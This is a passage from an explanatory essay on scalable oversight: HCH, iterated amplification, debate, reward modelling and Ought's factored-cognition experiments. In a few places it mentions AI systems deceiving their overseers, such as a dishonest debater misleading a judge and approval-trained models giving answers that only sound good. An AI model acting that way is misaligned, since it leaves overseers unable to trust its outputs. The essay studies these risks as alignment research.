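The questions stay short because they contain only the original problem and the numbers i and j. Even if T is 2¹⁰⁰, neither number has more than 31 digits. For a machine that takes 1,000 steps, the tree is 1,000 levels deep and has 3¹⁰⁰⁰ nodes at the bottom, but it contains only about a million different questions. The tree's size doesn't affect the theorem, because the theorem assumes a model that already answers every question correctly.

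Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, proved a similar result for language models that call themselves. Their model can hand a subtask to a fresh copy, which works in its own context (the text a model can see at one time) and returns only its answer. With contexts of polynomial length, such a system can solve every problem in EXP, while a model that writes everything into one growing context can solve only problems in P. Yang and colleagues also proved that the system can't go beyond EXP, however elaborate the program that coordinates the calls, unless one of its components already does.

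Reaching EXP may take exponentially many levels of calls. With a fixed number of levels, the system reaches only PSPACE, and a single model can do as well by regularly summarising its notes. So we can't infer much from the theorem about a tree with ten levels, like the one cousin_it asked Christiano about. Yang and colleagues also point out that recursion doesn't shorten the input a call has to read. Pointers matter because, if the answer is in a long text, some call still has to find and read the right part.

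One experiment tested the idea by training a small model to evaluate Go positions on a 4×4 board. The model did better with recursive calls than in a single context, including on searches longer than those in its training data. But an exact solver had produced the training examples, so the model was learning a decomposition that was already known.

### No real model is optimal

In the discussion of Hubinger's results, a critic used them to question HCH, debate and similar methods. The critic argued that an optimal model under these methods would solve problems outside P, which no machine we can build in practice could do. We therefore can't build an optimal model. Since the existing safety arguments for these methods are about optimal models, the critic concluded that they don't establish that the models we can actually train would be safe.

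The correction for weak HCH strengthened this argument. The original result relied on the widely held but unproved belief that PSPACE contains problems outside P, whereas mathematicians have known since the 1960s that EXP contains such problems.

Hubinger agreed that arguments about an optimal model don't necessarily apply to real ones. But he didn't think this had to count against the methods, since it just means that someone must find guarantees that also hold for models that aren't optimal.

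Another commenter read the theorems as analogies. A learning algorithm deserves more trust if it comes with a proof that it would find the best strategy given unlimited data and computing power, even though nobody will ever have those. On this reading, P stands for whatever a human can do. The critic's first premise then becomes the claim that we can't build machines that solve problems humans can't, which is much less plausible. P is also a poor description of human ability. A person can solve a small logic puzzle of a type that is very hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P.

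The same commenter found the proofs for amplification less convincing than the one for debate, and this seems to me the more serious weakness.

In the debate proof, the players narrow down a disagreement, which is also how debate should encourage honesty in practice. The amplification proofs simulate a Turing machine one cell at a time, and nobody expects people to solve real problems that way. These proofs therefore don't show how people would split up a question about transit systems.

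Irving and colleagues had been cautious from the start, calling the complexity arguments "analogies only" and accepting that no practical system will play a debate perfectly. They hoped near-optimal players would sometimes miss arguments but not deliberately mislead the judge, and admitted this was "far from a solid argument".

Later work on debate has produced some guarantees for players with limited computing power. These guarantees are needed because a dishonest debater can produce an argument whose flaw an equally capable opponent can't find in a reasonable time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by restricting how one debater, Alice, may split up a claim. She divides it into subclaims and states which are true. Her opponent, Bob, then either objects that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim for the next round.

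Suppose a claim counts as true if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob randomly picks one of the papers she counts as supportive, he has at least a (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding an error. If she says instead that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 papers to find it. The rules let him object to such a fragile argument, and Alice then loses.

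If Bob has a 1/4 chance in every round, he finds a false claim after three rounds with a probability of at least 1/64, so he needs about 64 attempts, or a few times that to be confident. Checking every claim in a tree with three rounds of 99 papers would take 99³ = 970,299 checks. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only for verdicts.

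Their guarantee covers only problems that split up in this robust way, and it assumes that the human judges the final subclaim correctly and that an opponent looks for errors. A node in HCH could check a random sample of the answers it receives, but only if the person thinks to do so and has enough budget left.

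## Iterated amplification: training a model to imitate the tree

The theorems about HCH assume a model that already answers every question correctly. Iterated amplification is a procedure for getting closer to such a model, starting from a real person and a model that answers at random.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X, and write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the team of H and several copies of X. H receives a question Q, asks X a subquestion Q₁ and gets an answer A₁. H repeats this for k subquestions, where k is fixed in advance, and then gives a final answer A. X learns to produce A directly from Q.

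If Xₙ is the model after n rounds, the aim of the next round is

Xₙ₊₁(Q) ≈ H(Q, Xₙ) for every question Q

This is the level-by-level definition of HCH with "≈" in place of "=", because a trained model rarely copies its target perfectly. X₀ provides no useful help, so X₁ imitates H working alone, and each later model imitates H working with a better helper. In practice the rounds aren't clearly separated, and the target keeps changing as X is trained.

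This requires answering more questions than any person could, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate H's part of the work. H′ should need far fewer examples than X does, because it only has to learn which subquestion to ask next and how to combine the answers.

Training consists of four processes that run at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the program records each transcript: Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A.
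2. H′ trains on the transcripts, learning to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The program keeps only each question and its final answer.
4. X trains on these pairs by supervised learning, in which each adjustment makes the recorded answer more likely.

H has to keep providing examples for H′ throughout training, because as X improves, it returns answers that H has never had to respond to. To keep the training target steady, Christiano and colleagues built the team from a running average of X's recent versions instead of the latest one. Early tests suggested this made training more stable.

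X learns what counts as a good answer from H's final answers, so nobody has to write it down. In the transit example, H decides how much a shorter commute is worth against years of construction, and X picks up that judgement. The team can also be inefficient. X still has something to learn if ten copies of X together do 10% better than one, though training stalls if they do no better. The copies can work one after another, and they have none of the conflicting interests that hold back human organisations.

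### Following a permutation for thirteen steps

One of the tasks in the 2018 experiments involves a permutation, which is a rule σ that shuffles a set of items. σ¹³(x) is the item you reach by starting at x and following the rule 13 times. Suppose the items are the numbers 1 to 8, and σ sends

1 → 4 → 2 → 7 → 5 → 1 and 3 → 8 → 6 → 3

H can look up a single step of σ and always gets the correct result. For anything longer, H halves the power:

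σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x)))

σ⁶(x) = σ³(σ³(x))

σ³(x) = σ(σ(σ(x)))

To find σ¹³(1), H asks X for σ⁶(1), which is 4, and then for σ⁶(4), which is 2. Finally, H looks up σ(2) and answers 7.

At the start of training, X's answers are random, so H's answer about σ¹³ is worthless. But H can work out σ² and σ³ correctly from lookups alone, so X learns these first. Once X is reliable on them, H can work out the powers from 4 to 7, including σ⁶. After X has learned those, H can work out the powers from 8 to 15, including σ¹³. Two more doublings reach 63, the highest power in the experiment. The worthless early answers do no lasting harm, because the program discards each question-answer pair after X has trained on it about ten times.

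The measured accuracies followed this order. The team was slightly less accurate on each range of powers than X was on the range below, because the team needs several correct answers from X. For example, if X gets sixth powers right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the team gets σ¹³ right 0.95² ≈ 90% of the time. X imitates the team and was always a little less accurate than it. So X has to become very good at low powers before it can do well on high ones.

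The training questions also have to include the subquestions. If X had trained only on thirteenth powers, it would never have learned σ⁶, and H would have kept getting useless answers. The program therefore first picked one of the five ranges (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 or 32–63) at random, and then a power within it.

### Why one level of splitting is enough

A complete tree for σ¹³(x) is still manageable, with two questions about σ⁶, four about σ³ and 13 lookups. But the ten-level tree that cousin_it described has more than a billion nodes. In iterated amplification, the team asks only one layer of subquestions and never builds the full tree. X can answer each subquestion directly because earlier training taught it to imitate the lower layers. An answer therefore takes only a handful of calls, however deep the tree it replaces.

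Programmers use a similar technique called dynamic programming, in which they store the answers to small problems in a table and reuse them to solve larger ones. Iterated amplification replaces the table with a neural network, which can answer questions that weren't in its training data but can also get them wrong.

X sees only questions and final answers during training, so it doesn't have to reason the way the team did. In the example above, 1 returns to itself after five steps, so σ¹³(1) equals σ³(1). A model that learned to spot such loops could skip most of the work, although H's method doesn't use them. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole. A method that forced models to reason in trees would probably be less competitive. The drawback is that a person can approve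 of every step in the tree and still not know how X arrives at its answers.

### What the 2018 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five tasks, with a hand-written program in place of H. They counted how often training had to call that program.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k steps of σ? | Take half the steps, twice | 7,000 |
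| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable that other variables define? | Evaluate the variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of points containing x? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
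| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all inputs that fit a pattern with gaps? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

For comparison, they trained models on the correct answers by ordinary supervised learning, which took tens of millions of examples. Models trained by amplification learned the same tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. These models needed hundreds to thousands of times fewer demonstrations from the program, and the only correct answers they received directly were to simple questions, such as a single step of σ.

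Producing the training answers roughly doubled the computation per question. Each answer took three to ten calls to X and H′, but X then trained on it about ten times, so producing the answers took about as much computation as training on them. A second machine produced them in parallel, so training took no longer in wall-clock time.

The model also read each large set of facts, such as the list of connections in a network, only once and then answered many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster. The problems grew from size 8 to size 64 as X's accuracy improved. Ordinary supervised learning needed this gradual increase too.

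In the shortest-path task, the program queries X with the same question it is meant to answer. To find the first step from x towards y, it queries X for that step and gets a second candidate by either querying X again or picking a random neighbour of x. It then checks that both candidates are neighbours of x, queries X about distances, and keeps the candidate that seems closer to y. Circular questions like this can leave HCH without a unique answer. In this task, the program can look up which points are neighbours, and it returns a question mark when X's answers are inconsistent. A person asking circular questions about economic policy would have few such lookups to rely on.

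Christiano and colleagues listed several simplifications in their experiments. A program did the splitting, so the results don't show whether people can split up real problems, or whether a model could learn their messier methods. A computer could also work out the correct answers to all five tasks, which made progress easy to measure, but the method is meant for tasks where no such answers exist. X learned by copying answers, whereas in many important applications they expected to learn a reward function from the team and train X to maximise it. They also had a suitable mix of training questions from the start. For a real problem, the designers would have to make sure the mix covers every subquestion likely to come up.

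The result is narrow but useful. The loop can be stable and efficient without anyone scoring the answers, provided that the splitting is sound. The small number of demonstrations is the most encouraging part, because human time is scarce. Christiano and colleagues expected real tasks to need many more, since imitating a person might take a high-quality language model. Such models are now common, so this is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2018. The harder question is still whether people can provide sound splits.

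### The same loop with a score

Iterated amplification is very similar to a method for learning board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls its version expert iteration. The expert is a slow program that searches through possible continuations of a game, and the apprentice is a neural network that picks a move immediately. The apprentice plays against itself to generate positions, the expert finds a good move in each, and a new apprentice learns to imitate those moves. The expert then uses the new apprentice to guide its search, and the cycle repeats.

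Their experiments with the board game Hex show the effect of each half of the cycle. They trained a network to imitate a search that simulated 10,000 games per move. The network alone played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When they used a network of this kind to guide the search, the guided version beat the original in 97% of games. Doubling the number of simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%.

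According to Anthony and colleagues, learning speed depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice and how closely the next apprentice matches the expert. Progress in iterated amplification therefore depends on how much capability H's coordination adds and how much is lost in distillation.

AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe, used such a loop to reach superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go, starting from random play. For each position, its network gives a probability for every move, p, and a prediction of the game's result, v. A search guided by the network then produces better move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules determine the actual result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training minimises

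(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small term that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. The expression −π · log p draws the network's first instincts towards the conclusions of the search, much as X learns to imitate the team. The expression (z − v)² draws the network's predictions towards what actually happened, and iterated amplification has nothing that corresponds to it.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, an essay from October 2017, Christiano presented AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, as a proof of concept for iterated amplification. In the comments on a later repost, he agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments. A game of Go has a winner even if both sides play random moves, and the program can learn from that result. In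 iterated amplification, if H always forgets maintenance costs when comparing transit systems, X learns to forget them too, and there is no comparable result to correct either of them.

Christiano dropped the score because nobody knows how to write one that captures what people care about. He thought that searching for the best way to achieve a simple real-world goal would not preserve a model's alignment. If a model already tries to help, letting it think for longer might make it both smarter and better aligned. But this is a hope about how people and models reason together, and AlphaZero's success is not evidence for it.

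### Using the team as a judge

So far, X has learned by copying the team's answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls this imitative amplification. With unlimited data, training time and model size, it leads to HCH.

In approval-based amplification, X proposes an answer, the team rates it, and X learns to earn high ratings. As with max-HCHᴬ, the answers may go beyond what a person would write, or they may only sound good. The limit is a tree in which every person consults a model that has learned to win the approval of other people with similar models. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that such a tree is safe. If the team instead works out its own answer first and rates X's answer by how close it comes, the limit is HCH.

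Recursive reward modelling also uses ratings but, as in RLHF, trains a second model to predict them and trains the agent on those predictions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) suggests using agents trained this way to help the user rate the next agent. Its example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and comment on how the characters develop. The assistants are also trained from ratings, on tasks that are each easier than writing a novel.

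Leike and colleagues describe this as an instance of iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation. For this to work, judging a result must be easier than producing it, and the assistants must cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the ending makes sense, the agent may write one that doesn't. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes by the assistants lead to larger ones in the agents they help to train. Hubinger adds that the agent can learn long-term strategies that rating one answer at a time would not reward, which makes it more capable and potentially more dangerous.

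Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. The judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side can change the judge's mind. The central assumption is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the best strategy is to tell the truth. In a first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Having two agents compete to convince it raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

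Debate differs from amplification mainly in who looks for the weak points in an answer. In amplification, H has to think of a revealing subquestion, whereas in debate the opponent has an incentive to find one. For example, suppose there are 1,000 possible destinations and the judge can compare any two. If Alice names anything but the best one, Bob can name a better one and win, so a debate needs only two statements. An amplification tree built from such comparisons needs about ten levels. This advantage disappears if amplification also trains its questioner to expose inconsistencies. Unlike the copies of X, which have no position to defend, a debater who has made a false claim has a reason to stand by it.

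### Language models that learn from their own assisted work

Several methods from 2026 give a language model help, then train it to do equally well without that help. They differ from iterated amplification mostly in what the help is and in how anyone knows the assisted answer is right.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), the help is a verified solution. The teacher is the same model as the student, but it also sees the solution, and it changes each round as the student does. The experimenters tracked how the language model Qwen3-8B responded to a fixed set of wrong attempts at problems during training. Both student and teacher became less likely to stop after a wrong solution and more likely to continue with a word such as "Wait" that begins a correction. So the teacher improves along with the student, as the team does in iterated amplification.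 But the method needs verified solutions, and nobody has those for the comparison of transit systems.

*Procedural Memory Distillation* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) helps the model with a memory of strategies that worked and mistakes that kept recurring. A copy of the model with the memory teaches a copy without it, and the finished model doesn't use the memory. This resembles the way X learns to imitate the tree. However, the system again learns what works from an automatic checker, and it doesn't divide problems into subquestions.

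LADDER, an earlier method described in *VERIFY-RL* (2026), comes closer to decomposition. The model generates easier versions of a hard problem, trains on the ones it can solve and works its way up, much as X learns σ³ before σ⁶. But the easier versions are only for practice, whereas in iterated amplification H uses the answers to the subquestions to answer the original question. *VERIFY-RL* also criticises LADDER for offering no mathematical guarantees about the versions it generates.

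Some methods don't need known answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes one called Self-Verified Distillation, which starts with only a list of questions. The model writes several solutions to each question, checks them itself and trains on those that pass. This improved its results in mathematics, science and coding. Like iterated amplification, the method uses no external score, but it has no counterpart to H, so the model's own checks are the only standard.

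An experiment in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) suggests how badly a system can do when it trains only on its own conclusions. The task was to discover the hidden rule behind some artificial data. The system stayed consistent with itself but hardly improved, ending with about 54% accuracy on new data. With an independent checker, it reached 99%.

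The two results are compatible if training on a model's own answers mainly brings out abilities it already has, which the survey treats as an open research question. Self-checking would then help with familiar kinds of mathematics but couldn't reveal a rule the model has no grasp of. Iterated amplification also gets information from outside the model, because H keeps contributing and the team can look up facts. But X and the team can agree and both be wrong, so any progress beyond what the model already knows has to come from the way H splits questions and from those facts.

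Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied the assisted overseer on its own in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They built an AI assistant that splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each and gives a verdict. They tested it on 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. The assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people rated only the sentences the assistant was unsure about, and to 91.3% when they also saw the evidence it had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. Showing them the verdict as well made them rely on it too much.

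This is a working example of amplification, in which people and a model judge better together than either does alone. But it covers only half of the loop, since the experiments measured how accurate the ratings were and did not use them to train a better assistant for the next round. The benefit also faded as the raters gained experience, until even the evidence stopped helping. An amplification step that works at the start of training may therefore need to be redesigned later.

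### Whether any laboratory uses the full method

No lab is publicly known to have trained a deployed model with the full method, in which people split up questions, a model answers the pieces, and the next model learns from the combined answers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that this is also true of scalable oversight protocols in general. Companies don't publish everything about their training, so someone may have tried it privately.

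Parts of the loop are attractive for reasons unrelated to oversight. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers what could happen if developers spend much more computing power on letting models reason at length during training, and it raises the possibility of recursive self-improvement through iterated distillation and amplification. Used this way, the loop makes models more capable and could run without anyone judging what a good answer is. A company could therefore adopt the loop without the human judgement that was supposed to make it safe.

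The safe version may also require too many resources. In 2017, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that his basic strategy could eventually train harmless agents as good as the best of their kind. A commenter on the AlphaGo Zero essay was much more pessimistic about a narrow version, in which distillation uses only supervised learning that people have reason to trust. The commenter gave a 10% chance that building a generally capable agent this way would take at most five times as long as building one without regard for safety, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long. These are all personal guesses, and the experiments on five small puzzles can't settle whose are closer.

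## Can hard problems be split into small pieces? Tests with people

In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used puzzles that they already knew how to split. But the person H has to work out how to split a question about transit policy, and iterated amplification is only useful if people can usually find a way to split a question. The factored cognition hypothesis is the claim that they can. Ought began testing parts of it with volunteers in 2018, and the results were mixed at best.

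### Two versions of the hypothesis

Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from a question that one person couldn't answer in 15 minutes, such as what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. If that person can delegate to 100 copies of themselves, and each copy to 100 more, the two layers add about 2,500 hours of work. Ought wants to know which tasks, if any, would still be impossible with further layers.

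Each piece has to be self-contained, so that someone can do it without knowing about the larger task. Goldhaber and Evans point out in *Solving math problems by relay* that this is unusual, because in most teams everyone knows what problem they are working on. The pieces also have to be short, because a model needs many examples to learn from, and it is far easier to record thousands of people working for ten minutes than for ten years.

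The weak version of the hypothesis is that several copies of an agent, working together, do at least somewhat better than one. The strong version is that enough short pieces can match any amount of long thought. Write f(x, n) for the best answer to question x that n workers with 15 minutes each can produce, and g(x, T) for the answer of one person who thinks about x for a time T. The strong version is then:

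For every x and T, there is some n for which f(x, n) is at least as good as g(x, T).

A single round of iterated amplification needs only the weak version to hold. Over many rounds, the weak version has to hold for each new model, and the gains must not shrink too fast. If the first round makes the model 10% better, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, the model will never be more than about 21% better than it was at the start. The method doesn't need the full strong version, because it only has to keep up with other AI systems built with the same technology, on tasks that people care about. It needs something between the two versions, and the better those other systems are, the closer this is to the strong one.

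Both versions concern only what the tree can do. A tree could solve every problem and still be unsafe.

### Christiano's obstacles

Christiano set out his case in his 2016 essay *Capability amplification*. In his example, an agent can't say whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water, but it can give the amount of each that dissolves in a litre (360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar). A person who asks for both amounts can work out that sugar is about six times as soluble.

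He thought amplification should be easier than building a good AI from scratch, because it starts from an agent only slightly worse than the one it has to produce, and because it can be extremely wasteful. If the original agent takes a second, the amplified version can take a day.

But amplification might get stuck. Christiano calls a barrier an obstruction if no agent below it can be amplified to match one above it. In an example he constructed, your brain contains a random rule that turns any sequence of bits into a 0 or a 1, and the only way to use the rule is to read you the sequence, one bit per second. If each copy of you works for N seconds, no copy can take in a sequence of N + 1 bits. More copies don't help, because the results for short sequences carry no information about longer ones.

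How much this matters depends on what the rule encodes. If it encodes how to make accurate predictions, an AI without it could lose out to a rival that has it. Christiano wasn't worried about losing meaningless bits, and he could tolerate losing information about a person's values, since an AI that stays under human control can learn those later.

The obstacle that interested him most was a concept slightly too complicated for any single copy to understand. His example is the leap from no calculus to general relativity, which he later discussed with cousin_it, but here the copies have to write a very good textbook on the theory. Even if no copy can understand relativity in its one day, together they must produce individual sentences that explain it correctly. Christiano commented that this "sounds like a hard problem".

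Eliezer Yudkowsky put a similar challenge to Christiano. He imagined copies who start the day knowing arithmetic and can understand algebra by the end of it, and asked how they would ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. Yudkowsky chose this example because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough to use. He didn't see how the copies could do it unless they were operating a machine they didn't understand. Christiano replied that the two of them disagreed about how far thinking can be broken up, and hoped to settle this by testing simple, concrete tasks.

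His optimism depends on the threshold that he thinks most adults have crossed and chimpanzees have not. An agent below it gets stuck at some level, no matter how many copies of it work together, while an agent above it can be amplified indefinitely.

The theorem that a tree with pointers can compute anything a computer can gives him little support, because somebody still has to write the program for relativity. In HCH, that work also has to be done in short pieces.

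Christiano considered amplification less tractable than his other research problems and thought it probably suited philosophers better than machine-learning researchers. He still recommended experiments with people, and suggested that it might be easier to study a related problem, how non-experts could quickly evaluate an expert's argument. Ought later tried a version of this second problem, after an earlier experiment on solving problems from scratch.

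### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay game based on an idea by Buck Shlegeris. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require some programming. A simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player worked on a problem for ten minutes, leaving notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player who had not seen any of this before took over for ten minutes, and so on until someone found the right answer.

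In total, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems and solved four.

According to Goldhaber and Evans, one player alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. The relay players put in 48 hours (about 288 turns), or 72 minutes per problem. So the average problem received about as much work as one person would have needed, but 90% remained unsolved. This suggests the relay was slower, but it doesn't show by how much. The work was spread very unevenly, and 15 of the 40 chains had five players or fewer. Goldhaber and Evans didn't run a rigorous comparison, so they conclude only that inexperienced players are "probably" less efficient in a relay.

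The alignment researcher Rohin Shah had made a much bolder prediction before anyone played. For a problem that would take one person about five hours, he expected the relay to need more than 50 times as long, which is over 250 hours, or 1,500 turns. His intuition was that the players would never finish. The whole experiment included less than a fifth of that work, so it was too small to test his estimate.

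The longest chain shows one way that relays fail. Its 41 players spent nearly seven hours in total trying to count the numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program recorded which digits a number had used, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The mistake was still there at the end of the chain. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the code, and each player had only ten minutes, which wasn't long enough.

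The notes also caused trouble. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read what others had tried. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In some chains this worked well. Players solved one problem in three attempts and got within 0.00000001 of the answer to another.

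Another participant told the researcher John Wentworth that players mostly repeated each other's work until one of them, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. If so, some of the four successes aren't evidence for factored cognition. Goldhaber and Evans don't report this, and in their example of the three attempts, players build on one another's work.

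The relay also differs from HCH because every player saw the original problem and inherited all the notes, whereas a person in an HCH tree sees only their own question. In 2019, Ought moved on to Mosaic, a program that let people split questions into trees of subquestions.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought (2020) reported its other main experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. As Evans noted when announcing it, the experiment used only human participants and no machine learning. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false. A second expert added quotes from the review to undermine the argument.

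The judges hadn't read the review. At depth 0, the simplest condition, they saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with short quotes for and against it. At depth 2, the argument had subclaims between the claim and the quotes, and each judge looked at one step. Some judged whether a set of quotes supported a subclaim. Others assumed that the subclaims were true and judged whether the main claim followed. At least four people rated each step, and the argument passed only if every step did.

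Ought collected 2,722 ratings of arguments about 51 reviews. It had enough ratings to analyse 49 of the depth-2 arguments, which had 4.2 steps on average.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been correct about 51% of the time. Splitting helped, especially in catching false claims, but the judges also rejected more than half of the true ones.

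These figures overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose how to combine the ratings after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read, on average rating most false claims as more likely true than false. The rule that worked best at depth 2 therefore relied on the most sceptical judge, and in practice a claim failed if any judge rated any step below about 23%. When Ought used the median rating and a threshold of 75% instead, only 55% of the verdicts were correct, which is no better than at depth 0.

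Ought examined the errors under a less strict rule, which accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes described "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". A reader of the whole review would realise that these were immature adults, since one had finished college. But the evidence was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the second expert had only 200 characters to answer with.

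In eight of the nine cases, judges failed to notice that something was missing. For example, one argument was meant to show that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None of them established that the reviewer was excited about the politics, and in fact the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotes, and no quote stated what was missing from the argument.

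True claims often failed because the evidence for them was indirect. For example, a reviewer can lead readers to think a film is good by describing its scenes, even if no single sentence praises it. In six of the twelve cases, Ought thought the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect for a small tree. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the twelve.

Ought proposed larger trees and rebuttals in the form of claims, which could have exposed the gap in the argument about China. These changes seem sensible, but Ought had not tried them. It also couldn't show that depth 2 was better than depth 1, even though some depth-2 judges had more text to work with. This matters a lot because iterated amplification depends on performance continuing to improve as trees get deeper.

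The experiment also didn't test what is probably the hardest part of the work, deciding how to split a problem without seeing all of it. Someone in HCH may have to do this. The experts who split up the arguments in the experiment had read the entire review, worked for Ought, and had instructions to choose claims that suited a tree of depth 2.

### Wentworth's argument from organisations

Wentworth thinks people who have done this kind of work at a company with more than a dozen employees could have predicted all this. He presented his argument as a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered opinions were usually kinder. A defender of HCH might say that its members, unlike office workers, are all trying to help. Wentworth replies that most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help too. He thinks their organisations work badly because it is hard to coordinate people and hard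 to divide a problem so that those working on one part need to know little about the others.

Wentworth gives the example of a business owner and a lawyer writing a contract. The owner knows what the business needs but knows no law, and the lawyer has the opposite problem. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a much better one than the two could together. He doesn't think people have found a general solution to this problem, despite having had centuries to look and plenty of money to gain.

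Production lines show that some work splits extremely well. But Wentworth argues that factored cognition can be a basis for aligning AI only if the large majority of real thinking tasks can be split.

One commenter on his post, who had worked on many engineering teams, agreed. The commenter said that a team of ten can design a better device than any of its members could alone, but only if they constantly explain things to each other, until their knowledge overlaps heavily. Sometimes the best way to fix a laser problem is to change an algorithm, and only someone who knows about both will notice. The commenter was sure that 100 people with a tenth of the time each would fail.

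Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH for other reasons, thought Wentworth was too confident. Economists usually attribute the inefficiency of organisations to conflicting interests among their members, but copies of one person have the same interests. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal but still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

Another commenter described a shared house where, early in the pandemic, the residents spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They eventually replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching COVID. Although the residents trusted each other completely, negotiating was hard because they struggled to know how much an action would burden somebody else. Dai accepted that working this out takes effort, but pointed out that HCH has an unlimited supply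 of free labour to do it.

Shah gave a different reason for optimism. A company must train every employee to follow an elaborate procedure, but a model that will be copied needs training only once, so the same budget can teach the copies a much more sophisticated procedure. Wentworth accepted this point, but added that if HCH depends on such procedures, researchers should be testing them on people now.

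Wentworth was less impressed by Shah's argument from size. Shah argued that if each agent asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Something might change at enormous sizes, but he saw no particular reason to expect a change, or to expect that it would be good.

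Wentworth gives strong evidence that people do not split problems well by default. The evidence is weaker that copies of one person would also do badly after practising a shared method, because no human organisation is made up of such copies.

### Could the tree match Ramanujan?

Even a perfectly coordinated team may lack an ability that one expert has. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* illustrates this problem with the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who wrote down nearly 3,900 results, many of them new, and often couldn't explain where they came from. A friend once read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of any length. He said he had known the answer must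 be a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then "the answer came to my mind".

A tree could easily solve the puzzle as stated. The two sums are equal when

x² = n(n + 1)/2

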